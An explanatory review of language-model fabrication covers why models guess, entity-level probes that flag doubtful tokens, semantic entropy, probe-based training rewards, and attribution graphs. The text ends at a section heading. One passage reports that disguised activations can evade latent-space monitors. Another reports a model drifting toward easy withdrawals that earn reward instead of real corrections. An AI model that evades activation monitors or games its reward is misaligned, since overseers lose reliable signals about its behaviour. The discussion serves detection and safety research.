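# Showing users where a language model's fabricated content comes from, and whether this builds trust

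## Fabricated content and what a user can be shown about it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Along with correct answers, they produce false names, dates, citations and other details in equally fluent prose. Most researchers call this hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A more neutral word is fabrication, meaning specific content in a model's output that is false or unsupported but stated as fact. Fabrications often occur in entities, which are named people, places, dates, works or citations, each of which can be checked on its own.

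Besides trying to make models fabricate less, developers can try to show users which parts of an answer to doubt and where those parts came from, so that users might accept correct answers and catch false ones. How well this can work depends on what a display can reveal, which in turn depends on what fabrication is and how it arises.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested several chatbots on facts about the first author, Adam Kalai. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT for the title of his doctoral dissertation. It answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. ChatGPT got the university right but made up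 the title and gave the wrong year. The dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001. Marking the title and the year would help a reader more than a warning on the whole answer.

### Contradicted and unsupported content

Machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the input document does not support, even a true one. This work led to a standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which cannot be verified from it.

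*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the example of a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that answers "Charles Dickens" contradicts the reference text. A model that names the right author and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797" goes beyond the reference text, though the addition may well be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the user supplies a document that dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the document.

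Writers disagree on what counts as the source. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, defines extrinsic hallucinations as those inconsistent with the training data, so an answer that has gone out of date does not count, even though the user still gets a wrong answer. A label such as "unsupported" therefore means little unless the display shows whether the answer was checked against the supplied document, the training text or facts about the world.

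### How a model produces text

The software first splits text into tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word. It splits DEEPSEEK, for instance, into D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model receives these chunks rather than the letters one by one, which makes the letters hard to count.

Each token becomes a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes the list for a token with the help of the lists for the tokens before it. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer is thus a product of many small predictions:

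P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Activations are the numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. A single activation rarely means anything to a person, but some directions in the space of activations correspond to concepts people can recognise, such as "this is a city". These directions are called features. If h is the list of activations at a given layer and token, and v is the feature's direction, the dot product h · v measures how strongly the feature is present. Some features respond to whether a name is familiar to the model, and they influence whether it answers or declines.

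This loop generates a birthday from token probabilities without looking it up. For Einstein, many training documents push the probability towards one date. For an obscure person, the model may have learned that a date belongs in the gap but not which date, so the probability spreads over much of the calendar and the software picks a day. One would therefore expect three attempts to give three different dates. The printed answer does not show the spread in the token probabilities.

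### Why models guess

Some people object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests madness or an incomprehensible failure. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares a model to a pupil who hasn't studied and invents an answer for a tiny chance of a mark. Most pupils are too embarrassed to do this. But training rewards a model for a lucky guess and penalizes a wrong one no more than any other failure to answer correctly, so models learn to always guess, and developers then have to train them not to.

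Kalai and colleagues state the argument mathematically. They start with a base model, the result of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They turn the base model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with birthdays, the classifier must do badly, so the model must produce errors.

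For such arbitrary facts they derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's estimate for unseen events: if a fifth of the items in a sample occur only once, about a fifth of future draws will be items that the sample does not contain. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

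err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question allows (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model assigns probabilities that match frequencies, like a forecaster who is right to say "70% chance of rain" because it rains on 70% of such days.

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, we should expect base models to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This figure leaves out the bound's correction terms. With δ set to zero, the full formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for a hundred million. For ten thousand, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random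 and written in one fixed way, and that the training text contains no errors. According to the paper, allowing varied wording or errors in the training text would probably raise the error rate. The result covers only base models, since later training can make a model less calibrated and more willing to abstain.

An earlier version of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of this earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probability is distributed over the facts.

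The bound explains the invented birthday better than the invented dissertation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, that publications usually appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references. Publications should therefore have a low singleton rate, but invented references are a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the model stores such facts, since a neural network is a less reliable record of titles than a database.

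Not every error comes from a gap in knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. The questions were designed as traps, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models err in ordinary use. Still, a display that attributes every fabrication to missing knowledge will sometimes be wrong.

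After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and truthful, which reduces fabrication. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining fabrication partly to how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so always guessing gives the best expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If that penalty is t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's probability of being right is greater than t. A penalty of 3 points, for example, sets the threshold at 75%.

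The usual grading counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show how often a model answers incorrectly. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher than its GPT-5-mini, with 20.6% correct compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, while GPT-5-mini did so for only 20.8% because it declined to answer most of the questions.

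Researchers disagree about whether fabrication is inevitable. According to Karpowicz's summary in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), Xu and colleagues argue that every model must fabricate because no model can learn every computable function, while Suzuki and colleagues hold that enough good training data can make the rate negligible. Kalai and colleagues call fabrication inevitable only for base models, since a system that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never fabricates. Karpowicz's own impossibility theorem applies only when a query makes parts of the model compete over the same fact.

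In practice the rates are still high on hard questions. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models, and their published scores imply wrong answers on about 28% of questions for Gemini 3 Pro, 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4. Claude's rate is low largely because it declined to answer about a third of the questions, while Gemini declined about one in a hundred. Most of the researchers work or worked at OpenAI, they used default settings, and they do not present the test as a controlled comparison. Newer models have since replaced all four. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, such as the years in which a Mexican general was vice president, so everyday error rates should be lower.

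### Five questions about an answer

Someone reading the dissertation answer might want to know several things about it, each requiring a different method and different access to the model.

| Question | Kind of method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which part is fabricated? | Check each entity against a search engine or database; ask again and compare the answers; look for improbable tokens; train a probe, a small classifier that reads "fabricated" from the activations | Output text for the first two, then token probabilities, then activations |
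| What inside the model produced it? | Trace which features influenced the output, then change one during generation to see whether the output changes | Activations, and the means to alter them |
| What text does it rest on? | Source attribution: link the statement to the prompt, a retrieved document or training text | Output text with the prompt and documents; training data for the last |
| What explanation does the model give? | Ask for one, then test whether it matches the process that produced the answer | Output text to ask; altered prompts or activations to test |
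| How sure should the user be? | Estimate a confidence and compare it with how often similar answers proved right | Output text from repeated runs, token probabilities or activations |

What a company can show users depends largely on its access to the model. A company that uses a commercial model through its maker's API gets the output text and sometimes token probabilities, but usually not activations or training data. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its activations, but few developers publish the training data.

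No single kind of detection method works best in every case, and Alansari and Luqman list where each tends to fail. Checking against outside sources is only as reliable as the sources. Comparing repeated answers misses subtle errors, and methods based on the model's uncertainty often miss errors made with confidence, which are the ones users most need to be warned about. Even accurate confidence figures don't guarantee correct answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answered every question wrongly would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0% confidence to each answer. Its users would be protected only if they read those figures and acted on them.

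### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is acting on the system's output, for instance by pasting the dissertation title into a bibliography unchecked. Trust and reliance don't always match. A student with an hour left may paste in a title she doubts, and a librarian who trusts the chatbot may still check every reference from habit. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of which answers people accepted.

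Trust is calibrated, in Lee and See's sense, when it matches what the system can do, so that users trust it more where it is more reliable. (Kalai and colleagues use "calibrated" to describe the model's probabilities, but here it describes the person.) Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. On the SimpleQA figures, a user who accepted everything from Gemini 3 Pro would accept about 28 false answers in every hundred, and one who rejected everything would reject 71 correct ones. A user who believed the model is right about seven times in ten would be correct about its average accuracy but still couldn't tell which answers to accept.

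## Labelling fabricated passages and training a detector to flag them

A user who knows that a model is right about seven times in ten still has to work out which parts of an answer to check. This is harder in long answers, where true and invented details often appear in the same sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that scores every token as the model produces it, so a display can shade doubtful words while the answer is still appearing. They had chatbots write thousands of answers full of names and dates, had another model check those details on the web, and trained a probe to predict the results from the chatbot's activations.

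### Entities instead of claims

Earlier systems for checking long answers, such as SAFE and FActScore, split the text into separate claims, search for evidence on each and compare the claim with what they find. This is thorough but slow, because a single sentence can yield tens of claims, and each may need several searches and model calls. The method is also a poor fit for a token-level detector, because it rewords each claim to stand alone, so the verdict no longer corresponds to particular words in the answer, and it cannot start until the sentence is complete.

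Entities have a clear beginning and end, so a checker can label each one separately. In ChatGPT's answer about Kalai's dissertation, the checker can mark the title and the year as fabricated and leave the university unmarked. Each token then gets the label of the entity it belongs to.

A drawback of labelling entities is that many errors lie in the relation between real things. For example, a sentence may claim that someone joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 when that person was never a member. Obeso and colleagues partly address this by counting an entity as correct only if it is right in the context of the sentence. When the error is not in a single name or number, their labelling procedure sometimes marks a whole phrase. Even so, most labelled passages are short, with half at five tokens or fewer and nine in ten at thirteen or fewer. The researchers did not design the method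 to detect faulty reasoning or answers that contradict a document the user has supplied.

### Eliciting fabrications and labelling them

A detector must be trained on many examples of fabrication, and ordinary questions often produce vague answers with little to check. The researchers started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers, and built a set about ten times as large, LongFact++. For most of it, they had a Claude model propose 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and write 20 questions on each. They added 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 questions that demand references and 500 questions about landmark American court cases. Less famous cases were not useful because the models often refused to answer questions about them, which left nothing to label.

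Each question included a request for as many specific names, numbers, places and dates as possible. The answers are therefore denser in checkable detail than everyday chat, and probably in fabrication too.

Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then copied out the entities in each answer word for word, looked for evidence and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as fabricated. Claude occasionally returned a passage that the answer did not contain, so the researchers discarded any passage they could not match to the original text. This check does not catch wrong labels on passages that do appear in the answer.

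### How many of the labels are wrong

In one of Obeso and colleagues' two main audits of the verdicts, a person who could not see Claude's labels used the web to check 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

For the other check, the researchers had a model reword passages from Wikipedia and then insert known errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Across 100 passages, Claude found 729 of the 904 inserted errors, or 80.6%. It also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as fabricated. The researchers warn that real answers are probably harder to check than text based on Wikipedia, so the procedure may be less accurate on real answers.

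A false-alarm rate of 15.8% does more damage than it seems to, because supported entities far outnumber fabricated ones. Suppose that 20% of the entities in a set of answers are fabricated. For 1,000 entities, the audit's rates imply the following:

| | Labelled fabricated | Not labelled fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually fabricated | 161 | 39 | 200 |
| Actually supported | 126 | 674 | 800 |
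| Total | 287 | 713 | 1,000 |

Only 161 of the 287 "fabricated" labels (56%) are correct. That share would fall to about 36% if the fabrication rate were 10%, and rise to 77% if it were 40%.

The two kinds of labelling error, misses and false alarms, carry different weights when the detector is trained. Claude correctly labelled every inserted error it extracted, so all 175 misses were passages it had not extracted. Training treats these passages as ordinary background text, which the researchers give a tenth of the weight of a labelled entity. False alarms count at full weight, as examples of fabrication.

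The false alarms in the labels probably follow a pattern. The researchers instructed Claude to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" when in doubt, and that label counts as fabricated. True facts that are hard to find online are therefore likely to be labelled as fabricated, and a probe can learn this bias. If the false alarms were random, a probe trained on thousands of answers could average them out and become more accurate than its labels.

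The test scores would not reveal this either, because the same procedure labels the long answers used for testing, so a high score on them means that the probe agrees with Claude. When the researchers used a stronger labeller, Claude Opus 4, on 224 answers, the probes' scores rose by only about 0.01. This is mildly reassuring, but two closely related models may well make the same mistakes.

### Training the probe

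As the chatbot generates token i, it computes a list of activations hᵢ at each layer. The probe reads the list at a layer about 95% of the way through the stack and turns it into a probability that the token belongs to a fabricated entity:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of hᵢ, b is a single number, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b. Like a feature, the probe corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. Because the chatbot computes hᵢ anyway, running the probe adds almost no computation.

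Training the probe requires a penalty for wrong scores. The standard choice is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which equals −log p for an item labelled "fabricated" and −log(1 − p) for one labelled "supported", where p is the probe's score. Applying BCE to every token separately is a problem because a labelled passage is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong.

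Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. These are the right scores, but the token-by-token penalty is about 7.0, nearly all of it from the first three tokens. Training would therefore raise the probe's scores for "born" and "in", even though these words are almost never a sign of fabrication.

Obeso and colleagues therefore add a term that looks only at the highest score in each passage, which they call the span-max loss. In the example this penalty is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. If the birth year were in fact correct, the same scores would cost −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and training would push the highest score down. So a fabricated passage needs only one high-scoring token, while a supported passage needs low scores throughout. The full penalty combines both terms:

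L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over all labelled passages s. The labels yᵢ and yₛ are 1 for fabricated and 0 otherwise, and the weight aᵢ is 10 inside a labelled passage and 1 elsewhere. The researchers raise ω from 0 to 1 during training, so the loss depends on every token at the start and only on the highest-scoring token in each labelled passage by the end.

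This suits a display because the shading tends to fall on the doubtful digits or surname. In the paper's example of a legal answer, the yellow grows stronger with the score, and tokens below 0.4 stay unshaded. The designer chooses this cut-off. A lower one catches more fabrications but also shades more true statements.

In a variant of the probe, the researchers also insert small components called low-rank adapters (LoRA) into the chatbot's layers below the probe, and train them so that the activations separate fabricated from supported entities more cleanly. Because the adapters change how the chatbot generates text, they can also make its answers worse.

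Altering Llama-3.1-8B made its answers worse. In the setting that produced the best-known results, the altered model won only 34% of comparisons with the original, as judged by GPT-4.1, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. The researchers then added a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. With the penalty at a suitable strength, the altered model won 53% of comparisons and kept its MMLU score, and detection was almost as accurate. They recommend this version for practical use.

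### How much the probe finds

Detectors are usually measured by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fabricated entity a higher score than a random supported one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so the researchers also report how many fabrications a detector finds when its cut-off is set to wrongly flag 10% of supported entities. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B. The long answers respond to questions from LongFact, and the medical answers respond to questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions that the researchers kept out of training.

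| Method | Long answers, AUC | Fabrications found at 10% false alarms, long answers | Medical answers, AUC | Mathematics, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (spread of the next-token probabilities) | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings over repeated answers) | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.88 |

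On long text, the probes detect hallucinations much better than asking the chatbot whether one of its own sentences contains one. Obeso and colleagues found that asking the chatbot gave AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers from the two Llama models, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia questions.

A reader would find a detector with an AUC of 0.90 less reliable than that figure suggests. In the earlier example of 1,000 entities, 200 of them fabricated, the probe with adapters would flag 145 fabrications and 80 true entities at a 10% false-alarm rate, assuming the labels are correct. About a third of the highlights would be mistaken, and the probe would miss 55 fabrications, more than a quarter of the total.

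The researchers call this reliability insufficient for deployment, and an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows why. They stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever the probe scored any token above 0.5 and replaced its answer with a statement that it didn't know. Out of every 100 questions, the model without the probe answered about 76, getting 21 right and 55 wrong. With the probe, it answered 19, getting 10 right and 9 wrong. The probe removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers but also over half the right ones. Highlighting leaves the answer visible, but the reader then has to decide whether to believe it.

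### Asking ten times: semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the method that the probes beat most clearly, was for a time the leading way to detect fabrication without checking outside sources. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), published in *Nature*. They wanted a measure of uncertainty that ignores wording. Token entropy rises when a model splits its probability between "He was born in Ulm" and "Ulm was his birthplace", even though both sentences state the same fact.

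For a short question, the version that Obeso and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. For each pair of answers, have another model (here GPT-4.1) judge whether each implies the other. If so, the two mean the same.
3. Link the answers that mean the same, so that they form clusters.
4. Take the share of answers in each cluster, p(c), and compute H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

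If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If seven name one date and three another, H is about 0.61 (with natural logarithms). If all ten dates differ, as they might for Kalai's birthday, H is at its maximum of 2.30. For long answers, the researchers cut the text just before an entity, generate ten short continuations and cluster them.

Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a long answer with 60 entities would need 600 continuations and up to 2,700 comparisons, each in both directions. But the method needs no labelled training data or activations, so a company can apply it to a commercial model that returns only text. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUC of 0.91 on short trivia answers and 0.85 on mathematics, both about level with the linear probe.

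On long answers, semantic entropy did about as well as token entropy or slightly worse for both Llama models, even though token entropy needs no extra answers. One likely reason is that a long text can be continued in many true ways. After "She published her results in", ten continuations might name several journals in which she did publish, and the method would count this variation as uncertainty. The method also misses errors that a model repeats. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times gets an entropy of 0, the same score as one that gives the right date ten times.

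In 2024, Kossen and colleagues tried to avoid the computation of sampling many answers by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. The probe was somewhat less accurate than the full method. Obeso and colleagues' probes differ mainly in being trained on the results of a web search, so they can in principle flag an error that the model would repeat every time.

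### Other models, short answers and mathematics

A company would like to label data once and reuse it for every later model. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on each of five models and tested it on answers from the other four. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. A probe they trained for Mistral-Small-24B on answers written by Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as one trained on Mistral's own answers.

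This loosens one of the limits on what companies can show users. A probe needs activations, but they can come from a model other than the one that wrote the text. Someone who buys answers from a commercial provider could feed them through an open-weight model and run the probe there, which requires only a second pass. However, the largest of the five models has 70 billion parameters, and the probes were less accurate on text from larger models. It is unclear how well a small open model could check the text of today's leading systems.

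Linear probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of probes trained on trivia when both were tested on trivia, where answers are short. But probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind when tested on long answers, however many examples they had. This is unfortunate, because trivia questions come with answer keys, while long answers need expensive labelling. The trivia test was also an easy case, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

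For mathematics, they tested whether the highest score anywhere in a solution predicted a wrong final answer. The AUC was 0.86 to 0.88 for Llama-3.3-70B, which is surprisingly good for a probe trained only on labelled facts. Part of this may be an artefact of length, because hard problems tend to need longer solutions and the maximum over more tokens tends to be higher. Comparing right and wrong solutions of equal length would help to settle this.

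The medical results are weaker evidence of transfer to a new field than they seem. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, but their training data, LongFact++, includes medical topics, and the same procedure labelled both datasets. The results mainly show that the probes work on new questions.

### Falsehood or unfamiliarity

Obeso and colleagues conclude from the transfer between models that the probes mostly capture signs of factuality that do not depend on the model. But a probe might instead respond to whether a detail is familiar to the model reading it. Most fabricated details are unfamiliar, so such a probe would score well on the tests without detecting falsehood itself.

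Two of the findings fit this reading. All the probes did worse on answers from larger models, and the researchers suggest that these answers contain true facts that the smaller models never learned. The probes would then flag unfamiliar truths as fabrications. The labels probably also count some obscure truths as fabricated, which would train the probes to do the same. The mathematics result is evidence against this reading, because a wrong algebraic step rarely involves an obscure name.

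A detector of unfamiliar content would highlight in yellow a correct detail about a minor composer or a small town, and leave a popular misconception unmarked. Someone who asks mostly about obscure subjects would learn to ignore the highlights. The experiments cannot show whether the detector responds to fabrication or to unfamiliarity, because the test sets were not built for it. Separating the two would require a set of well-known falsehoods and little-known truths.

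A highlight shows the reader which passage may be fabricated, but not why the detector flagged it. The same shade of yellow may mark a birthday that the model guessed, a fact about one scientist that it attributed to a similar one, and a true but obscure fact. The probe computes a single score from the activations at one layer, and that score contains no record of the steps that produced those activations.

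### Later probes

The linear probe is a very simple detector, and others have tried more complex ones. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a small multilayer neural network trained on Obeso and colleagues' labels. They report that the AUC on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.90 with a linear probe to 0.95 with their network.

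Until someone repeats the experiment, this gain is weak evidence that a more complex probe helps. At 10% false alarms, their network found 70% of fabrications and their linear probe 69%, so a user would hardly notice the improvement. Obeso and colleagues' probe with adapters found slightly more, 72%, and had an AUC of only 0.90. In the long-answer results, the accuracy and AUC columns are also identical to the last digit, though the two measures would rarely coincide. Token entropy and a related measure, perplexity, score near 0.5 in their tests, much lower than on the Llama models.

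### A probe as a training reward

A developer can use a probe to train the model to fabricate less, instead of warning users about fabrications. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, did this with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Reinforcement learning has a model try a task many times and strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward is hard to determine for factual writing because someone or something has to check every attempt. For the first 300 training steps, this checking cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search.

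The researchers first had Gemini label almost five million entities in Gemma's answers to LongFact++ questions. It checked each one twice, and conflicting verdicts counted as unclear. Gemini found 23% of the entities unsupported, close to the 20% assumed in the example above, and another 12% impossible to settle. From these labels and from graded attempts at correction, the researchers trained four probes. Training then ran roughly like this:

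1. Gemma writes an answer, one probe finds the entities in it, and another flags those that are probably fabricated.
2. For each flagged entity, Gemma writes many possible follow-ups. A follow-up either corrects the statement or withdraws it.
3. The remaining two probes estimate how likely each correction or withdrawal is to be a good one.
4. Their estimates become the reward, after the original Gemma has checked that the follow-up is readable and specific.

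In one case, Gemma wrote that Babe Ruth had won twelve World Series titles, some of them as a coach. It then stopped to check the claim and wrote that he had won seven, all as a player.

Goodfire reports that the method reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out questions. This compares the original Gemma, working alone, with the trained Gemma plus the probes, which interrupt it during writing and pick the best of 32 follow-ups for each flagged entity. The other set-ups show how much each part contributes:

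| Set-up | Reduction compared with the original Gemma alone |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model, with probes and inserted follow-ups | 31% |
| Trained model, with follow-ups that it does not see as it continues | 31% |
| Trained model, with probes and inserted follow-ups | 57% |
| The same, with the best of 32 follow-ups | 58% |

Someone who downloaded the trained model and used it normally would see about 10% fewer fabrications, with about 15.8 per answer compared with 17.5 for the original model. Most of the remaining reduction comes from inserting follow-ups into the text. Once an answer contains a correction, Gemma makes fewer false statements afterwards, and this happens to some extent even without training.

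Fabrications that the model withdraws also count as removed in the 58%, although the false statement stays on the page, followed by the withdrawal. The probes caught 56% of the fabrications that remained. The model corrected 22% of those, withdrew 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the labels and grades share whatever errors it makes, as in Obeso and colleagues' work.

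The probe that flags entities had an AUC of 0.94 when Gemini had marked out the entities beforehand. In actual use, another probe has to find the entities first, and performance under that condition matters more for a display. About 85% of the flags were then correct, a much higher share than in the example above, but the probes flagged only 56% of fabrications.

### Does such training spoil the probe?

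Many researchers are wary of rewarding a model for satisfying a probe that monitors its activations. The model might learn to produce activations that satisfy the probe while still fabricating, which would also leave the developer without a working detector. Bailey and colleagues gave this concern some support in 2024 with *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, which found that disguised activations can evade defenses that monitor a model's internal states.

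Goodfire replies that the model cannot increase its reward just by changing its own activations. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text, so the model in training can influence the readings only through the words it writes. The company adds that, after training, the probes for grading follow-ups worked equally well on the trained model's activations and still picked out better follow-ups when given more to choose from. Goodfire thinks it was easier for training to change the model's behaviour than its internal representations.

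The detailed results mostly support this. Without follow-ups in the text, the probes caught 62% of the original model's fabrications and 61% of the trained model's. With follow-ups inserted, the share fell from 62% to 56%. This could mean that the probes had become slightly less sensitive, or that the remaining fabrications were harder to spot. The experiment covers one mid-sized model and 360 training steps, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

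Freezing the copy does not stop the model from finding wording that easily earns a high reward, and there are small signs of this. Withdrawing a statement is easier than correcting it, and after 60 steps the model was successfully withdrawing about half of the caught fabrications, up from 13% before training, but correcting fewer than 3%, down from 4%. The researchers had anticipated this and added a penalty that grows when withdrawals become too common. By the end of training, the model corrected about 16% when it wrote a single follow-up.

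Another remaining side effect was that Gemma stopped keeping true statements that had been wrongly flagged. Before training, it left about 38% of them unchanged when follow-ups were inserted. After training, it changed or withdrew nearly all of them, because keeping a statement never earned a reward. The loss was small here, with about one false flag per answer, but a probe with as many false alarms as Obeso and colleagues' would turn many true statements into false or doubtful ones.

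In about 3% of answers, an early follow-up disrupted the rest of the text. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, for example, the model wrote that it knew of no such case, then continued to describe it and repeatedly retracted its statements.

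## Tracing a fabricated answer to computations inside the model

To explain why a model wrote a false paper title instead of declining to answer, researchers have to follow the computation from the prompt to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In one case, the researchers traced a wrongly attributed paper to the model's familiarity with the supposed author's name.

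### Building an attribution graph

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position, using a large number of small units called neurons. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be almost impossible to read. Lindsey and colleagues therefore draw their diagrams, called attribution graphs, with features:

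1. They train a replacement for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the neurons' output using 30 million features. Only a small share of these are active at any time.
2. They run a prompt. The replacement never matches the original model exactly, so they add an "error node" for each gap. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features, and the output token, up or down. The features and error nodes become the nodes of the graph, and the influences between them become its edges.
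4. They prune the graph by deleting nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
5. They look at passages of text that activate each remaining feature, give the feature a label, and merge features with similar roles into groups.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also shows a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

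The graph leaves some of the computation unexplained. An error node has no label, so nobody can interpret the influence that passes through it. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another, because the attention patterns are fixed from the original run.

### Testing a graph by intervention

The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer by a different route from Haiku. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku itself during generation. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", Haiku answered "Sacramento".

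The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But part of the agreement between the graph and the measured effects is automatic, because their technique holds features at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which forces the direct effects before that layer to match the graph. A change in the model's answer is better evidence, and the researchers give it the most weight.

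Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. A trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes, but understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, and the interventions can take longer.

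### Why Haiku declines some questions and answers others

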